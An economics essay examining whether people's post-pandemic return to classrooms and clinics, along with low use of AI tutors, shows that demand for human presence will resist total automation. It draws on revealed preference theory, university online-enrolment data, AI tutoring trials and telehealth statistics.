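# Demand for human presence as evidence against forecasts of total automation

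## The forecast, the objection and what people's choices can show

Total automation is a state in which machines do every paid task, at least as well and as cheaply as people could. Some forecasters expect it within decades. A common objection is that people want some services from other people and will keep paying for them however good the machines become. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a partial test of that objection. From early 2020, governments and employers moved much of teaching, medicine, shopping and office work online, and over the next few years many people got some say in whether to go back. A large return to classrooms and clinics is only limited evidence for the objection, because a machine was usually not one of the options.

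### What the forecast claims

The forecast of total automation combines a claim about what machines will be able to do with a claim about what people will then pay for. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, covers only the first claim. It asked 774 of them when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. A respondent could give an early date and still expect parents to keep hiring human nannies after it. Evidence about people's tastes therefore can't count against the survey's forecast.

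Tastes matter to the next claim, that machines will get the work once they can do it. If a machine supplies the same good for less, buyers switch, and the person who used to supply it loses paid work to the machine (displacement). The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this reasoning most people's mental model of AI and the economy. In standard growth models, as Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the share of income that goes to workers similarly falls towards zero with enough automation.

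### The objection

The weak point is the phrase "the same good". In *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind points out that people can care about how a task is done as well as its outcome. Computers have played better chess than people since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet by 2022 human chess was more popular than it had been since the 1972 world championship. Spectators evidently wanted to watch people. Susskind thinks the same can be true of care. Someone who is dying may want another being to feel their suffering, and a machine that feels nothing can't do that, however well it nurses them.

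More ordinary jobs have some of this too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, describes hiring a personal trainer. Books, videos and apps would have supplied the exercises for much less money, but Lee was paying for someone who would be disappointed if he didn't turn up.

History partly supports the objection, though less than its proponents tend to claim. A taste for human performers kept music alive as an occupation without protecting everyone in it. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* starts with the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895 and which removed the need for a skilled pianist. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. But a reader commented under the essay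 that the population had grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so the number of musicians per head had roughly halved. The musicians who accompanied silent films also lost their work to recorded sound, as the essay acknowledges.

On most versions of the argument, the taste for human presence does not have to be universal. A commenter at Understanding AI put the requirement at "a healthy minority" who prefer human waiters, doctors and teachers. Another reader, whom Lee quotes in *How to think like an economist about AI and jobs* (2024), called the argument "obvious cope" and suggested that human service would survive for the elite. The two might agree about tastes and still disagree about how many jobs a minority's spending can support.

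Evidence about classrooms and clinics has little bearing on two other objections that are often raised alongside this one. The first is comparative advantage, the subject of Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Even if machines are better at everything, leaving people idle wastes labour, so people may keep the tasks where they are least far behind. Susskind's example is Lionel Messi, who should leave knitting to others even if he is the world's fastest knitter. This argument doesn't require anyone to prefer people to machines, and, as Susskind says, it doesn't guarantee any particular level of wages. The second objection is moral. Many people think a human being ought to pass sentence in court, whatever they would personally prefer.

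### What a purchase reveals

People can tell an interviewer that they highly value human teachers without spending any money, so economists like to look at what people buy. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from her choices at given prices, an approach now called revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state the rule in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If a consumer buys a bundle of goods x at prices p when she could have bought another bundle y for the same amount or less (p·x ≥ p·y), she reveals a preference for x over y.

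Suppose a woman has $200 a month for piano lessons and other pleasures. In March her teacher charges $30 for a lesson at home and $20 for the same lesson by video. She takes four lessons at home, which leaves her $80, when four by video would have left her $120. She gave up $40 to have the teacher in the room, so the teacher's presence is worth at least $10 a lesson to her. In April the price of a home lesson rises to $45, and she switches to video. She could still have afforded four home lessons, with $20 left over, but she chose to keep the extra $100, so presence is worth at most $25 a lesson to her. Her willingness to pay for it, the most she would give up to get it, is between $10 and $25 a lesson.

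The April switch doesn't contradict the March choice, because the March bundle would have cost $260 at April prices. Samuelson's consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids revealing a preference for x over y on one occasion and for y over x on another. She would break it if March prices returned in May and she stayed on video with the same $200. Something besides price must then have changed; perhaps she has got used to the camera. Houthakker extended the rule to chains of choices in 1950, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to test it on a finite set of purchases.

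While schools were shut during the pandemic, students could not attend lessons in person at any price, so attending by video did not show that they preferred it. Only choices made once both options were available are evidence of preference. Where in-person and video attendance cost the same, a return to the classroom shows which one people preferred, but almost nothing about how strongly. The strength of that preference matters because a low price is likely to be the main advantage of machines.

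Stated preference is what people say they want or would pay when no purchase is at stake. What people say tends to differ from what they do, a gap researchers call hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) lists many definitions of the term, all with much the same meaning. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020) pooled 115 estimates from 77 studies and found that people overstated more for higher-valued products and for specialty goods. Human service in a world of cheap machines would probably be both, so surveys are likely to overstate by a large margin what people would pay for it. Surveys are still useful because nobody can yet buy the services of a robot nurse who matches a human one, and asking is one way to learn about options that people cannot choose between, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy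 notes in its entry on preferences.

### Presence and provision

Human presence means that the provider is physically with the customer, patient, pupil or colleague. Human provision means that a person does the work, whether in the room or at a distance. A piano teacher who gives lessons by video offers human provision without human presence. People tend not to distinguish the two in everyday speech, because until recently they mostly occurred together.

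| | In the room | At a distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person does the work | Teacher in a classroom, doctor in a clinic | Teacher or doctor on a video call |
| A machine does the work | Self-checkout, restaurant tablet, driverless taxi | Chatbot tutor or therapist |

The pandemic moved people along the top row of this table, and many of them later moved back. A teacher who taught remotely in 2020, for example, was still employed as a teacher. Total automation would be a move from the top row to the bottom one.

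### From leaving the screen to refusing the machine

People nevertheless draw conclusions about the bottom row from the top one, and the inference isn't silly. Lee makes it explicitly. He counts 84 million American jobs, about half the total, that nobody can do effectively over Zoom, and concludes that an AI model running in a data center can't do them either. To get from there to the claim that people will refuse the machine, one has to accept two further premises:

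1. The screen failed because nobody was physically there, and a machine can't be physically there either.
2. A machine working through a screen can do no better than a person working through one.

The trouble with the first premise is that a robot can also be physically present. Much of what video calls lacked was a body, which didn't have to be human. A doctor on a video call can't press on a patient's abdomen, and a teacher can't take scissors away from a six-year-old, but a sufficiently good robot could do both. Lee sees this problem and splits his 84 million jobs accordingly. For the 39 million that involve handling objects, he argues that versatile robots will need a great deal of maintenance and may cost too much to be worth using. That argument depends on engineering rather than on people's preferences. He relies on a preference for humans only for the other 45 million jobs, which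 involve serving patients, students, clients or the public. Even there, a patient's return to the clinic doesn't show whether they wanted a human or just a physical examination.

A video call is the old service with something taken away, while an AI service can be good at different things. It might cost almost nothing, answer at three in the morning, and give one pupil the attention that a video lesson spread over thirty. The premise that a machine on a screen can do no better than a person on one leaves out these possible advantages. Susskind's examples are automated checkouts, online tax programs and robo-advisers, which took over work that used to involve dealing with a person, and did so without imitating the friendly cashier or the accountant. He doubts that people's preference for a human process is lexicographic, meaning that they would choose the human however much better the machine's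 results became. Lee partly concedes the point, since he accepts that some people already prefer a chatbot therapist or don't think a human one is worth the extra money.

The reverse inference is no safer. A patient who is happy to see her doctor by video has given up the doctor's physical presence but still has a human providing her care, and she may be appalled at the idea of software replacing the doctor. So a lasting move to video isn't evidence that people will accept machines, although it does move the work to a channel that software can use.

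### Four questions for every case

How much a case can show depends on who made the choice, the price and quality of the options, what else came with human presence, and whether enough time has passed.

The person who chooses a product or service is often not the person who uses it. Even a family's shopping is a compromise. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that data on household spending are frequently inconsistent with the assumption that a household behaves like a single person, and that economists have turned to models in which its members bargain. Users have even less say in schools and hospitals, because a regulator may require attendance in person, an insurer may refuse to pay for video appointments, and an employer may order people back to the workplace. Lee suggests that convenience stores keep a clerk at the till because an unstaffed shop would invite theft. If so, the clerk's job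 is weak evidence of whether customers enjoy the company, and any machine that deterred thieves would put it at risk.

Price differences can make demand for human presence look stronger or weaker than it is. Susskind notes that some robots fold laundry more productively than people, but cost so much more than a cleaner that it makes sense to keep the cleaner. Keeping the cleaner for that reason doesn't show demand for the human touch. Differences in quality can mislead too. A lesson that a teacher with no training in remote work improvised over a weekend in March 2020 is poor evidence of how well remote teaching can work, and even weaker evidence of how well a machine could teach.

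A school provides childcare, meals and friends as well as lessons with a teacher in the room, so parents who were desperate for it to reopen may have cared mostly about the childcare. Economists since Lancaster (1966) have treated a good as a set of characteristics, each of which affects whether people buy it. A single choice shows only a preference for the whole set. Comparing groups helps a little, since adult students don't need childcare. Choices also depend on beliefs about their consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives choosing higher education as an example. A student may return to campus because she thinks employers respect it, even if she dislikes every lecture.

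Early choices may not last. *How are preferences revealed* lists passive choice and limited personal experience among the conditions that make people's behaviour a poor guide to their interests. Both were common in 2020 and 2021, when many people were using a service by video for the first time and others drifted back to old arrangements without really deciding. Its remedies include "active decisions", where people have to choose explicitly, and "asymptotic choice", the behaviour they settle into after long experience. But tastes can settle while the technology is still changing. Player pianos have had 130 years to displace the hotel pianist, so their failure to do so is informative, whereas a patient's refusal of a chatbot in 2023 is evidence only about the chatbots available then.

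## Schools and universities after remote teaching

American schoolchildren returned to the classroom almost completely, but a larger share of university students take courses online than before the pandemic. Nearly every public school in the United States had reopened full-time by the 2021–22 school year. Palmer (2026), in *Post-Pandemic, Online Ed Has 'Staying Power'*, cites federal figures showing that the share of university students taking at least one online course rose from 36% in 2019 to 73.4% in 2020, then fell to nearly 54% by autumn 2024.

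That share was already rising before the pandemic. Phil Hill, whose newsletter On EdTech covers a slightly narrower set of colleges, extended the 2012–2019 trend to 2024 and got a figure in the mid-40s, while the actual share was 54.8%. So the pandemic's lasting effect is probably nearer ten percentage points than eighteen. The effect does seem to have lasted, since the share in counts that cover a whole academic year has stayed within 0.4 percentage points for three years, at about 66%, according to On EdTech. That stability makes the recent figures better evidence of settled choices than anything from 2020 or 2021.

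The category "at least one online course" combines students who study entirely online with students who also attend in person. In autumn 2024, 26.5% took all their courses online, 28.2% mixed online and in-person courses, and 45.2% took none online, so nearly three quarters still went to some classes in person. Those who studied entirely online were no longer in a room with a teacher, but a person still taught them. The federal definition of distance education, quoted in *Distance Learners in Higher Education* by the Postsecondary National Policy Institute (PNPI), includes "regular and substantive interaction" with an instructor.

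### Who stayed online

In autumn 2024, 40.5% of graduate students took all their courses online, compared with 23.8% of undergraduates, who more often add an online course or two to a campus degree. Northern Illinois University reports that the share of its undergraduates studying entirely online rose from 3% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, while the share of its graduate students doing so rose from 16% to 30%. PNPI reports that 81.9% of students at for-profit colleges took at least one online course, compared with 55.2% at public colleges and 46.2% at private nonprofit ones.

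Federal data don't link students' ages to whether they study online. Shriner (2026), in *Seeing Part of the Picture*, therefore looked at the 89 colleges where every student is online, and found that 84% of their students were 25 or older, compared with 31% across degree-granting colleges. These colleges enrol only 12% of fully online students, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere, but a survey of 3,500 online learners by the company Risepoint also suggests that online students tend to be older. Whiteboard Advisors report that the learners surveyed had an average age of 37, 87% had jobs, and more than half had a child under 18.

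For someone like that, attending a seminar on campus means commuting, keeping the same evening free every week and perhaps finding a babysitter. A 19-year-old in a hall of residence doesn't have to do any of this. The older student may like having a lecturer in the room just as much and still decide that it isn't worth the trouble, so the difference in their choices is poor evidence that their tastes differ. It does suggest that for many adults the preference for a lecturer in the room is too weak to outweigh the inconvenience.

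Colleges also decide what to offer. According to PNPI, students can complete 20.4% of degree programmes wholly or partly online. Some students in lecture halls would presumably have studied online if they could, and some online students probably chose an online section because no others had places left.

### What students would pay to have the lecturer in the room

Aucejo, French and Zafar (2021), in *Estimating Students' Valuation for College Experiences*, tried to measure the value of presence directly. In late April 2020, with the campus shut, they surveyed more than 1,500 undergraduates at Arizona State University and kept 1,150 for the main analysis. Each student considered six situations for the coming autumn, which differed in whether classes were in person, campus social life had resumed, COVID-19 was under control and there was a vaccine. For each situation, students rated from 0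 to 100 how likely they were to enrol at each of seven prices, from 30% below their current costs to 30% above.

The 42 answers per student were enough to estimate the dollar value of features of college. In the model, p is the probability of enrolling, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by *a* if classes are in person and by *b* if campus life is open, and fall by *c* for every extra dollar of cost. In-person teaching is then worth *a/c* dollars to the student, and campus life *b/c*. With the pandemic under control, moving classes online would have deterred students from enrolling about as much as adding $547 to their annual bill, or 4.2% of the average net cost of $12,948. Losing campus social life was equivalent to adding $1,043, or 8.1%.

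Students varied widely around these averages. When Aucejo and colleagues estimated the model separately for each student, the median value of in-person teaching was around zero. A third of students preferred remote teaching at the same price, while the tenth who valued in-person teaching most would have paid more than $2,700 a year for it, about a fifth of the average bill. Students with a college-educated parent valued it at $926 on average, and those without one at $133. So some students did have a strong preference for human presence, as the objection to total automation requires, but they were a fairly small minority and many came from better-off families.

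These are stated preferences, since nobody had to pay the quoted prices. The usual hypothetical bias would make the true values lower still. Aucejo and colleagues could check the answers for one of the six situations, because it closely resembled what happened in the autumn of 2020. Of the students who had put their chance of enrolling at 90% or more, 96% enrolled, as did 92% of those who had put it below 50%. The answers pointed in the right direction but greatly overstated students' reluctance. The researchers reply that their estimates compare each student's answers with one another, so a student who is too pessimistic about every situation does not bias them.

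The $547 estimate may also be too low, because students had to say whether they would enrol at all, assuming no other college was open to them. A student who badly wanted a degree would have answered 100 every time. In the model, she would have placed no value on the classroom, even though she might have paid several hundred dollars to move from an online section to an in-person one at the same university.

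The ranking is more trustworthy than the amounts because most of these problems affect both values. Students valued campus life at nearly twice as much as in-person teaching, and even the $547 for teaching wasn't all for the lecturer, since a classroom has other students in it. Some of the value of campus life may also come from contacts that help with jobs later. Still, these students most wanted each other's company, and fellow students aren't paid to be there. A university that replaced its lecturers with software but kept its campus open might keep most of what students said they would pay extra for. The survey can't confirm this because it compared lecturers in the room with lecturers on a screen, not with software.

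### What schools provide besides teaching

Children and their parents had much less choice about returning to the classroom than university students did. The law requires children to attend school, and families also relied on school for childcare and for children to see their friends, whoever did the teaching. University attendance is voluntary and does not serve as childcare, and about a quarter of students there study entirely online. University students are also better than seven-year-olds at working alone, so childcare and the law cannot explain the whole difference between schools and universities. Still, the near-complete return to school would probably have happened even if parents had not cared whether a human did the teaching.

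Parents also had good reason to think that their children learned less from remote lessons. American pupils whose districts stayed remote for most of 2020–21 generally fell further behind, especially in maths, than pupils whose districts reopened early, and the losses were worst in high-poverty schools. This is evidence that classroom teaching worked better than the video lessons schools put together in an emergency, but it doesn't show what those lessons lacked. Teachers on a screen could still explain fractions, but they could not easily see who had stopped listening or do much to regain their attention.

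Families who wanted something else could teach their children at home or enrol them in a full-time virtual school. Both options grew during the pandemic, though together they still account for a small minority of pupils. In some places, leaving the classroom is becoming cheaper for families. Texas has started a voucher programme that pays for home schooling as well as private schools (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

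Absence is the other way pupils avoid school, and it involves more of them. A pupil is chronically absent if they miss at least a tenth of the school year. Before the pandemic, roughly 15% of American pupils were chronically absent, according to a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, which Michigan Capitol Confidential summarises. EdChoice's *Summer Reading* gives AEI's later figures of 28.3% at the pandemic peak and 22.6% in 2025. FutureEd's *Tracking State Trends in Chronic Absenteeism* collects the newest state data, which cover 18 states for 2025–26. Chronic absence fell in all 18 but remained above its pre-pandemic level in each, and only Rhode Island was within a percentage point of that level.

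Attendance is worse than before schools closed, and about seven or eight more pupils in every hundred now miss a tenth of the year. One might have expected it to improve if being without teachers had taught families how much they valued them. But the absences are not evidence that families prefer screens, because an absent pupil usually gets no lesson at all, and illness, anxiety and transport all keep children at home. Lessons also still matter for achievement. AEI reports that David Blazar and colleagues found that missing school still lowered achievement in Maryland and North Carolina, and that the effect was only about 10% smaller than before the pandemic. The more likely explanation for the absences is that going to school every day was partly a habit, and the closures broke it for some families.

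### AI tutors, with and without an adult

Unlike remote teaching, chatbot tutoring has a machine do some of the teaching. The results can be very good when a student is already working with the chatbot. In a 2025 experiment in a Harvard physics course, the median learning gain with a purpose-built AI tutor was more than twice the gain in an active-learning class, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested a model with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The model drafted messages in text chats about maths, and expert tutors checked every draft before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and the pupils did at least as well as those chatting with human tutors.

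The British trial is good evidence about how well the machine teaches, but it doesn't show whether pupils mind being taught by a machine. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) points out in its review of the trial that the pupils thought they were talking to a person.

Oreopoulos and Low studied pupils who had access to an AI tutor and knew it was an AI. Over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, they randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy's maths exercises in remedial sessions that a teacher or specialist was already running. Pupils in these grades could click once to open Khanmigo, a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual mixture of teacher-led practice and other software. Assignment to Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the implied gain from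 a full year of active participation reached 0.14.

The chatbot probably contributed little to the gains, because earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI predict gains of about the same size. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on a suggested prompt, or replies such as "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use of it didn't detectably change.

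With less supervision, pupils may not even open the software. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report two trials of an AI reading tutor with children in the first five grades. Some children worked alone, while others had a human helper who checked in, encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. Children were meant to use the tutor for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Those working alone averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, and between 39% and 47% of them never used it. Although the helpers spent part of each session talking, they added one minute of use a week in the first district and a little over four in the second, but reading scores didn't improve.

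| Trial | Who was with the pupil | How much pupils used the AI | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LearnLM Team, UK maths | Expert tutors, at a distance, checking each message | Every AI session was a tutoring chat | At least as much as with human tutors |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee maths | Teacher or specialist in the room | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year, probably from the exercises |
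| Robinson and colleagues, reading | No dedicated helper | About 2 and 5 minutes a week in the two districts | Comparison group |
| Robinson and colleagues, reading | Helper who didn't teach | 1 to 4 minutes a week more | No detectable gain over the comparison group |

Other schools have also seen low use. Jacobson (2026) reports in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that only 249 of 8,036 young pupils in Utah at risk of falling behind used the reading tutor Amira for the recommended time. Wendy Graham, a teacher in New Mexico whose son refused to try Amira, told Jacobson: "Kids don't do their best for robots; kids do their best for people."

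She may be right, and it would matter if she were. Her explanation resembles Timothy Lee's reason for hiring a personal trainer. But the trials fit another explanation about equally well, that most children avoid extra work unless someone makes them do it. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, compares Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of the class waiting for pupils to ask questions. "Some will; most won't," he says in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. On that view, a human tutor who waited for questions would fail too, and a machine that prompted pupils to work might succeed. Oreopoulos and colleagues have tested a chatbot that appears without being asked, in a program that lets pupils move on only after a correct answer. Chalkbeat reports that pupils with the chatbot were more accurate and did slightly better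 on a quiz a week later, although Oreopoulos and Low call the quiz gain small and imprecise.

The helper doesn't have to be a teacher. In the district where helpers made the larger difference, they were middle-school pupils with a free period. A need for somebody in the room would preserve some adult jobs in schools, but not necessarily skilled or well-paid ones.

Price will also influence what schools do. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their programme at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by around 0.3 standard deviations. At $15 per pupil, a district can accept a much smaller gain. Most districts could never afford a human tutor for every struggling pupil, so buying the software need not put many tutors out of work.

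### Schools that hand teaching to software

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has gone furthest in replacing teachers. AI software teaches the core subjects for about two hours a day, and adults called guides motivate students and support them emotionally. Tuition at most campuses is between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. The chain planned to grow from a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

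Parents who can pay that much could buy almost any human teaching they wanted, so their choice is evidence that some families will accept a machine as the instructor. It is harder to tell how many, since campuses can be small, and the original one in Austin had around 150 pupils in 2025. These parents are also still paying for human contact. WFIN's *AI is running the classroom at this Texas school* quotes Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie Price as saying that human connection "can never be replaced by AI", and the company advertises more human interaction than an ordinary school offers. Alpha has automated explanation and kept adults for encouragement, roughly the division of labour that the tutoring trials support.

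Alpha says its pupils score in the top 1% or 2% of the country. Researchers suspect that much of this is due to which families apply. A charter school would be a better test because it is publicly funded, free to parents and unable to choose its pupils in the same way. By spring 2026 Alpha had applied to open charters in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed. In all six states whose records reporters could examine, officials worried about what would happen to the teacher's role. Much of the rejection has therefore come from regulators, before most parents had a chance to choose.

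The first results from Arizona are poor. Alpha's leaders had forecast that after a year 65% of pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in maths. The Texas Tribune reports that, according to preliminary state scores, only 28% were proficient in English and 10% in maths. We can't tell how much the pupils learned without knowing where they started, and a human-taught school with the same intake might have done no better. The scores still count against the claim that results from expensive private campuses will carry over to everyone else. In the reading trials, too, the children who used the software tended to be already doing well. Alpha is now testing versions of its model with a much broader mix of pupils in two public schools in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts.

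## Doctor visits by video and the return to the clinic

American patients have gone back to the clinic for most kinds of medicine, but nearly half of mental health visits still take place by video or phone. Until March 2020 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, paid for remote appointments only in limited circumstances, mainly in rural areas. It then began to cover them for patients at home anywhere in the country. Among patients who had any service that Medicare would cover remotely, 48% had at least one remote appointment in 2020, according to the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs the programme. The share fell to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025.

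These figures make remote medicine look more common than it is. A patient counts as a telehealth user after one phone appointment in a year, even if the other nine appointments were in person. If everyone had five appointments a year and 5% of all appointments, chosen at random, were remote, the chance that all five of a patient's appointments were in person would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so about 23% of patients would count as users. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, which uses a government household survey, found that about 12% of Americans had a remote visit in 2023, while remote visits had levelled off at under 5% of all visits.

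Counts of visits are the better guide to how much care has moved. Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*, studied 411 million primary care visits in records from Epic, a company whose software many American hospitals and clinics use. The remote share was just over 8% in July 2022 and just under 6% in October 2025, with little change after mid-2023. For people with private insurance, FAIR Health's *Quarterly Telehealth Regional Tracker, January–March 2026* (2026) gives both kinds of figure. In that quarter 18.39% of patients had a telehealth claim, but telehealth made up only 5.51% of claim lines. (A claim line is one item on a bill, so a clinic visit with a blood test can add several.)

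In the first months of the pandemic, more than 40% of Medicare outpatient visits were remote. The share is now about 5%, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Outside mental health, patients have returned to the clinic almost as fully as students have returned to school.

### The exception

Terrence Liu and colleagues found that 45.1% of mental health visits were remote, compared with 3.3% of other visits, in survey data on 14,950 Medicare patients from 2021 to 2023 (HealthDay, 2026). Other visits are so much more common that the remote ones still came to 29 million a year, almost as many as the 31 million remote mental health visits, according to University of Utah Health's *Virtual health care is not just for mental health, study finds*. Many people therefore sometimes see a doctor by video about conditions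 such as diabetes, but they usually go to the clinic.

Billing records show the same pattern for mental health care. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.5 million Medicare patients. Telehealth made up 2.1% of their mental health claims before the pandemic, 54.4% from March to December 2020, and 42.9% from 2021 to 2023. The total number of claims was only about 4% higher in 2021 to 2023 than before the pandemic, which suggests that most telehealth sessions replaced in-person ones.

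The share may have slipped since then. The American Hospital Association's *Behavioral Health Outpaces Primary Care in 2024* cites an analysis of privately insured patients in which remote mental health visits fell from nearly 50 million in 2023 to just under 40 million in 2024. In Epic's records, a little over 26% of mental health visits were remote in October 2025, according to Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*. That figure may be too low, because the records come from hospitals and clinics and probably miss many therapists who work alone, who are more likely to work remotely. In *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, by Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues (2026), solo therapists made up 72% of the quarter of mental health specialists who worked remotely the most, and 61% of the quarter who did so the least.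 Even 26% is more than four times the rate in primary care.

### Why therapy and not blood pressure

Blood pressure checks moved back to the clinic, while talk therapy, often the first example people give of work that needs a human being, tended to stay online. This suggests that patients weren't returning mainly for the physical company of the person caring for them.

Part of the reason is that a therapist doesn't need to touch the patient. Of 57 clinicians surveyed for *Cancer Clinician Experiences With Telehealth Across Oncology Specialties*, 53 said that the need for a physical examination influenced whether they offered a remote visit. Differences between specialties fit this explanation. According to American Medical Association figures for 2024 reported in Health Capital Topics, 68.2% of psychiatrists held more than a fifth of their weekly visits remotely, compared with 3.7% of dermatologists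 and 1.8% of ophthalmologists, who have to look closely at skin and eyes.

Patients seem to reason in a similar way. *Consumer preferences for telehealth in Australia* describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical appointments for a repeat prescription, a check after surgery or a new physical symptom. They were least willing to accept a remote appointment for the new symptom. They also preferred the telephone to video, which suggests that their reluctance wasn't about missing the doctor's face.

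But the need for an examination can't fully explain why doctors see patients in person. An endocrinologist treating diabetes spends much of the time discussing blood results and adjusting doses, and could do much of that by phone. Yet only 24.2% of endocrinologists held more than a fifth of their visits remotely, about a third of the rate for psychiatrists.

The number of trips probably matters too. A patient in weekly therapy might have 40 sessions a year. If the office is half an hour away, that means 40 hours of travelling, compared with one hour for an annual check-up. She could therefore value a therapist's presence more than a GP's and still choose video for therapy. In the Australian experiment, people on average preferred a face-to-face appointment 20 kilometres away to any remote one. The estimates imply that they would switch at roughly 30 to 38 kilometres, if their dislike of travelling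 grows in proportion to distance. But these are stated preferences about a single appointment, and people may be less willing to make the same trip every week.

Most patients who use video don't live far from their therapist. Jorem and colleagues compared specialists who worked almost entirely remotely with those who did the least remote work. By 2023, the share of visits with patients living 20 miles or more from the office had grown by only 2.6 percentage points more in the remote group, and some of that growth came from existing patients who had moved away. Rural patients, who would gain most from skipping the trip, use remote therapy less than urban patients do. So most people having therapy by video could probably get to an office, as the pre-pandemic figures also suggest, but they or their therapists have decided that going there isn't worth the trouble.

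### Therapists' preferences

Patients didn't always choose whether to meet remotely or in person. Sousa, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing Or Losing In Behavioral Health*, surveyed 2,071 American adults in early 2023, including 571 who had received therapy or medication for their mental health in the past year. Of those in therapy, 21.6% said their clinician offered only remote sessions, and 9.0% said only in-person sessions. Where the clinician offered both, 24.4% said the clinician decided which to use. Across therapy and medication visits, 32% of patients did not agree that they usually got the kind of visit they preferred.

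The researchers also interviewed 26 people with depression or bipolar disorder, who cared more about being in the room for therapy than for medication appointments, which many saw as a transaction. One said that "the therapeutic relationship is the treatment in therapy". Yet in the survey, 80% of therapy patients had at least one remote session in the past year and only 42% had one in person, while patients seeing someone about medication were about equally likely to have had each kind. The comparison is rough because the interviewees had more serious conditions than most of the survey's respondents, but it suggests that therapy went online partly against patients' wishes.

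Therapists have their own reasons to avoid the office. Hailu, Huskamp and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of Mental Health Specialists Who Shifted Their Practice Entirely to Telemedicine*, found that 13% of 51,309 mental health specialists worked only remotely in 2022. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 16.6% in the counties with the most expensive housing and 8.8% in those with the cheapest. They suggest that office rents and long commutes explain this. Therapists are also scarce, so those who give up the office can still expect to fill their appointments. Some of the patients Sousa and colleagues interviewed looked for care elsewhere when they had no choice of format, but evidently too few patients left to bring most remote therapists back to the office.

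Doctors and their employers influence the format in primary care as well. *Variations in Physician Telemedicine Provision* (Apathy, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2.4 million visits in three health systems between March 2020 and the end of 2021. The health system explained 16.3% of the variation in whether a visit was remote, and the doctor explained 7.7%. Patients' age, sex, race, insurance, number of diagnoses and whether they were new to the doctor together explained only 2.3%. So whether a visit was remote or in person is often weak evidence of what the patient would have chosen. Patients' tastes could still matter, because two people of the same age and sex can want different things, and more than half the variation remained unexplained.

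### Payment rules

A sceptic could say that all this reflects what insurers pay for. At the end of 2020, Congress made Medicare's coverage of remote mental health care permanent, but it has extended most other remote coverage for only a few months or years at a time. Clinics have more reason to invest in a service they know Medicare will keep paying for.

One way to test this is to look at patients whose insurer isn't paying. Decker (2025), in *Use of Telehealth in Nonmetropolitan and Metropolitan Areas, United States 2021-2023*, breaks down visits by who paid for them. The figures for metropolitan areas are:

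| Main source of payment | Share of mental health visits held remotely | Share of other visits held remotely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | 53.4% | 3.7% |
| Medicare | 49.1% | 3.2% |
| Medicaid (insurance for people on low incomes) | 32.7% | 6.0% |
| The patient, or nobody | 54.8% | 3.6% |

The gap is as wide for patients who paid for themselves as for those with private insurance. Insurance rules could still affect self-paying patients indirectly, since a clinic set up to suit Medicare will treat its other patients in much the same way. But the rules are an even weaker explanation for the return to the clinic. Medicare covered remote visits for ordinary medicine without a break from March 2020 to September 2025, yet their share of visits fell from over 40% to about 5% over that period.

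Medicare's temporary rules lapsed when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and most patients could no longer count on coverage for a remote visit from home. Mental health care was the main exception, according to the American College of Physicians. Mehrotra and colleagues found that in the first 17 days of October, the share of visits held remotely was 24% lower than in the summer for patients in traditional Medicare, and 13% lower for those in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version. These are relative falls, so a 24% drop would take a share of 5% down to 3.8%.

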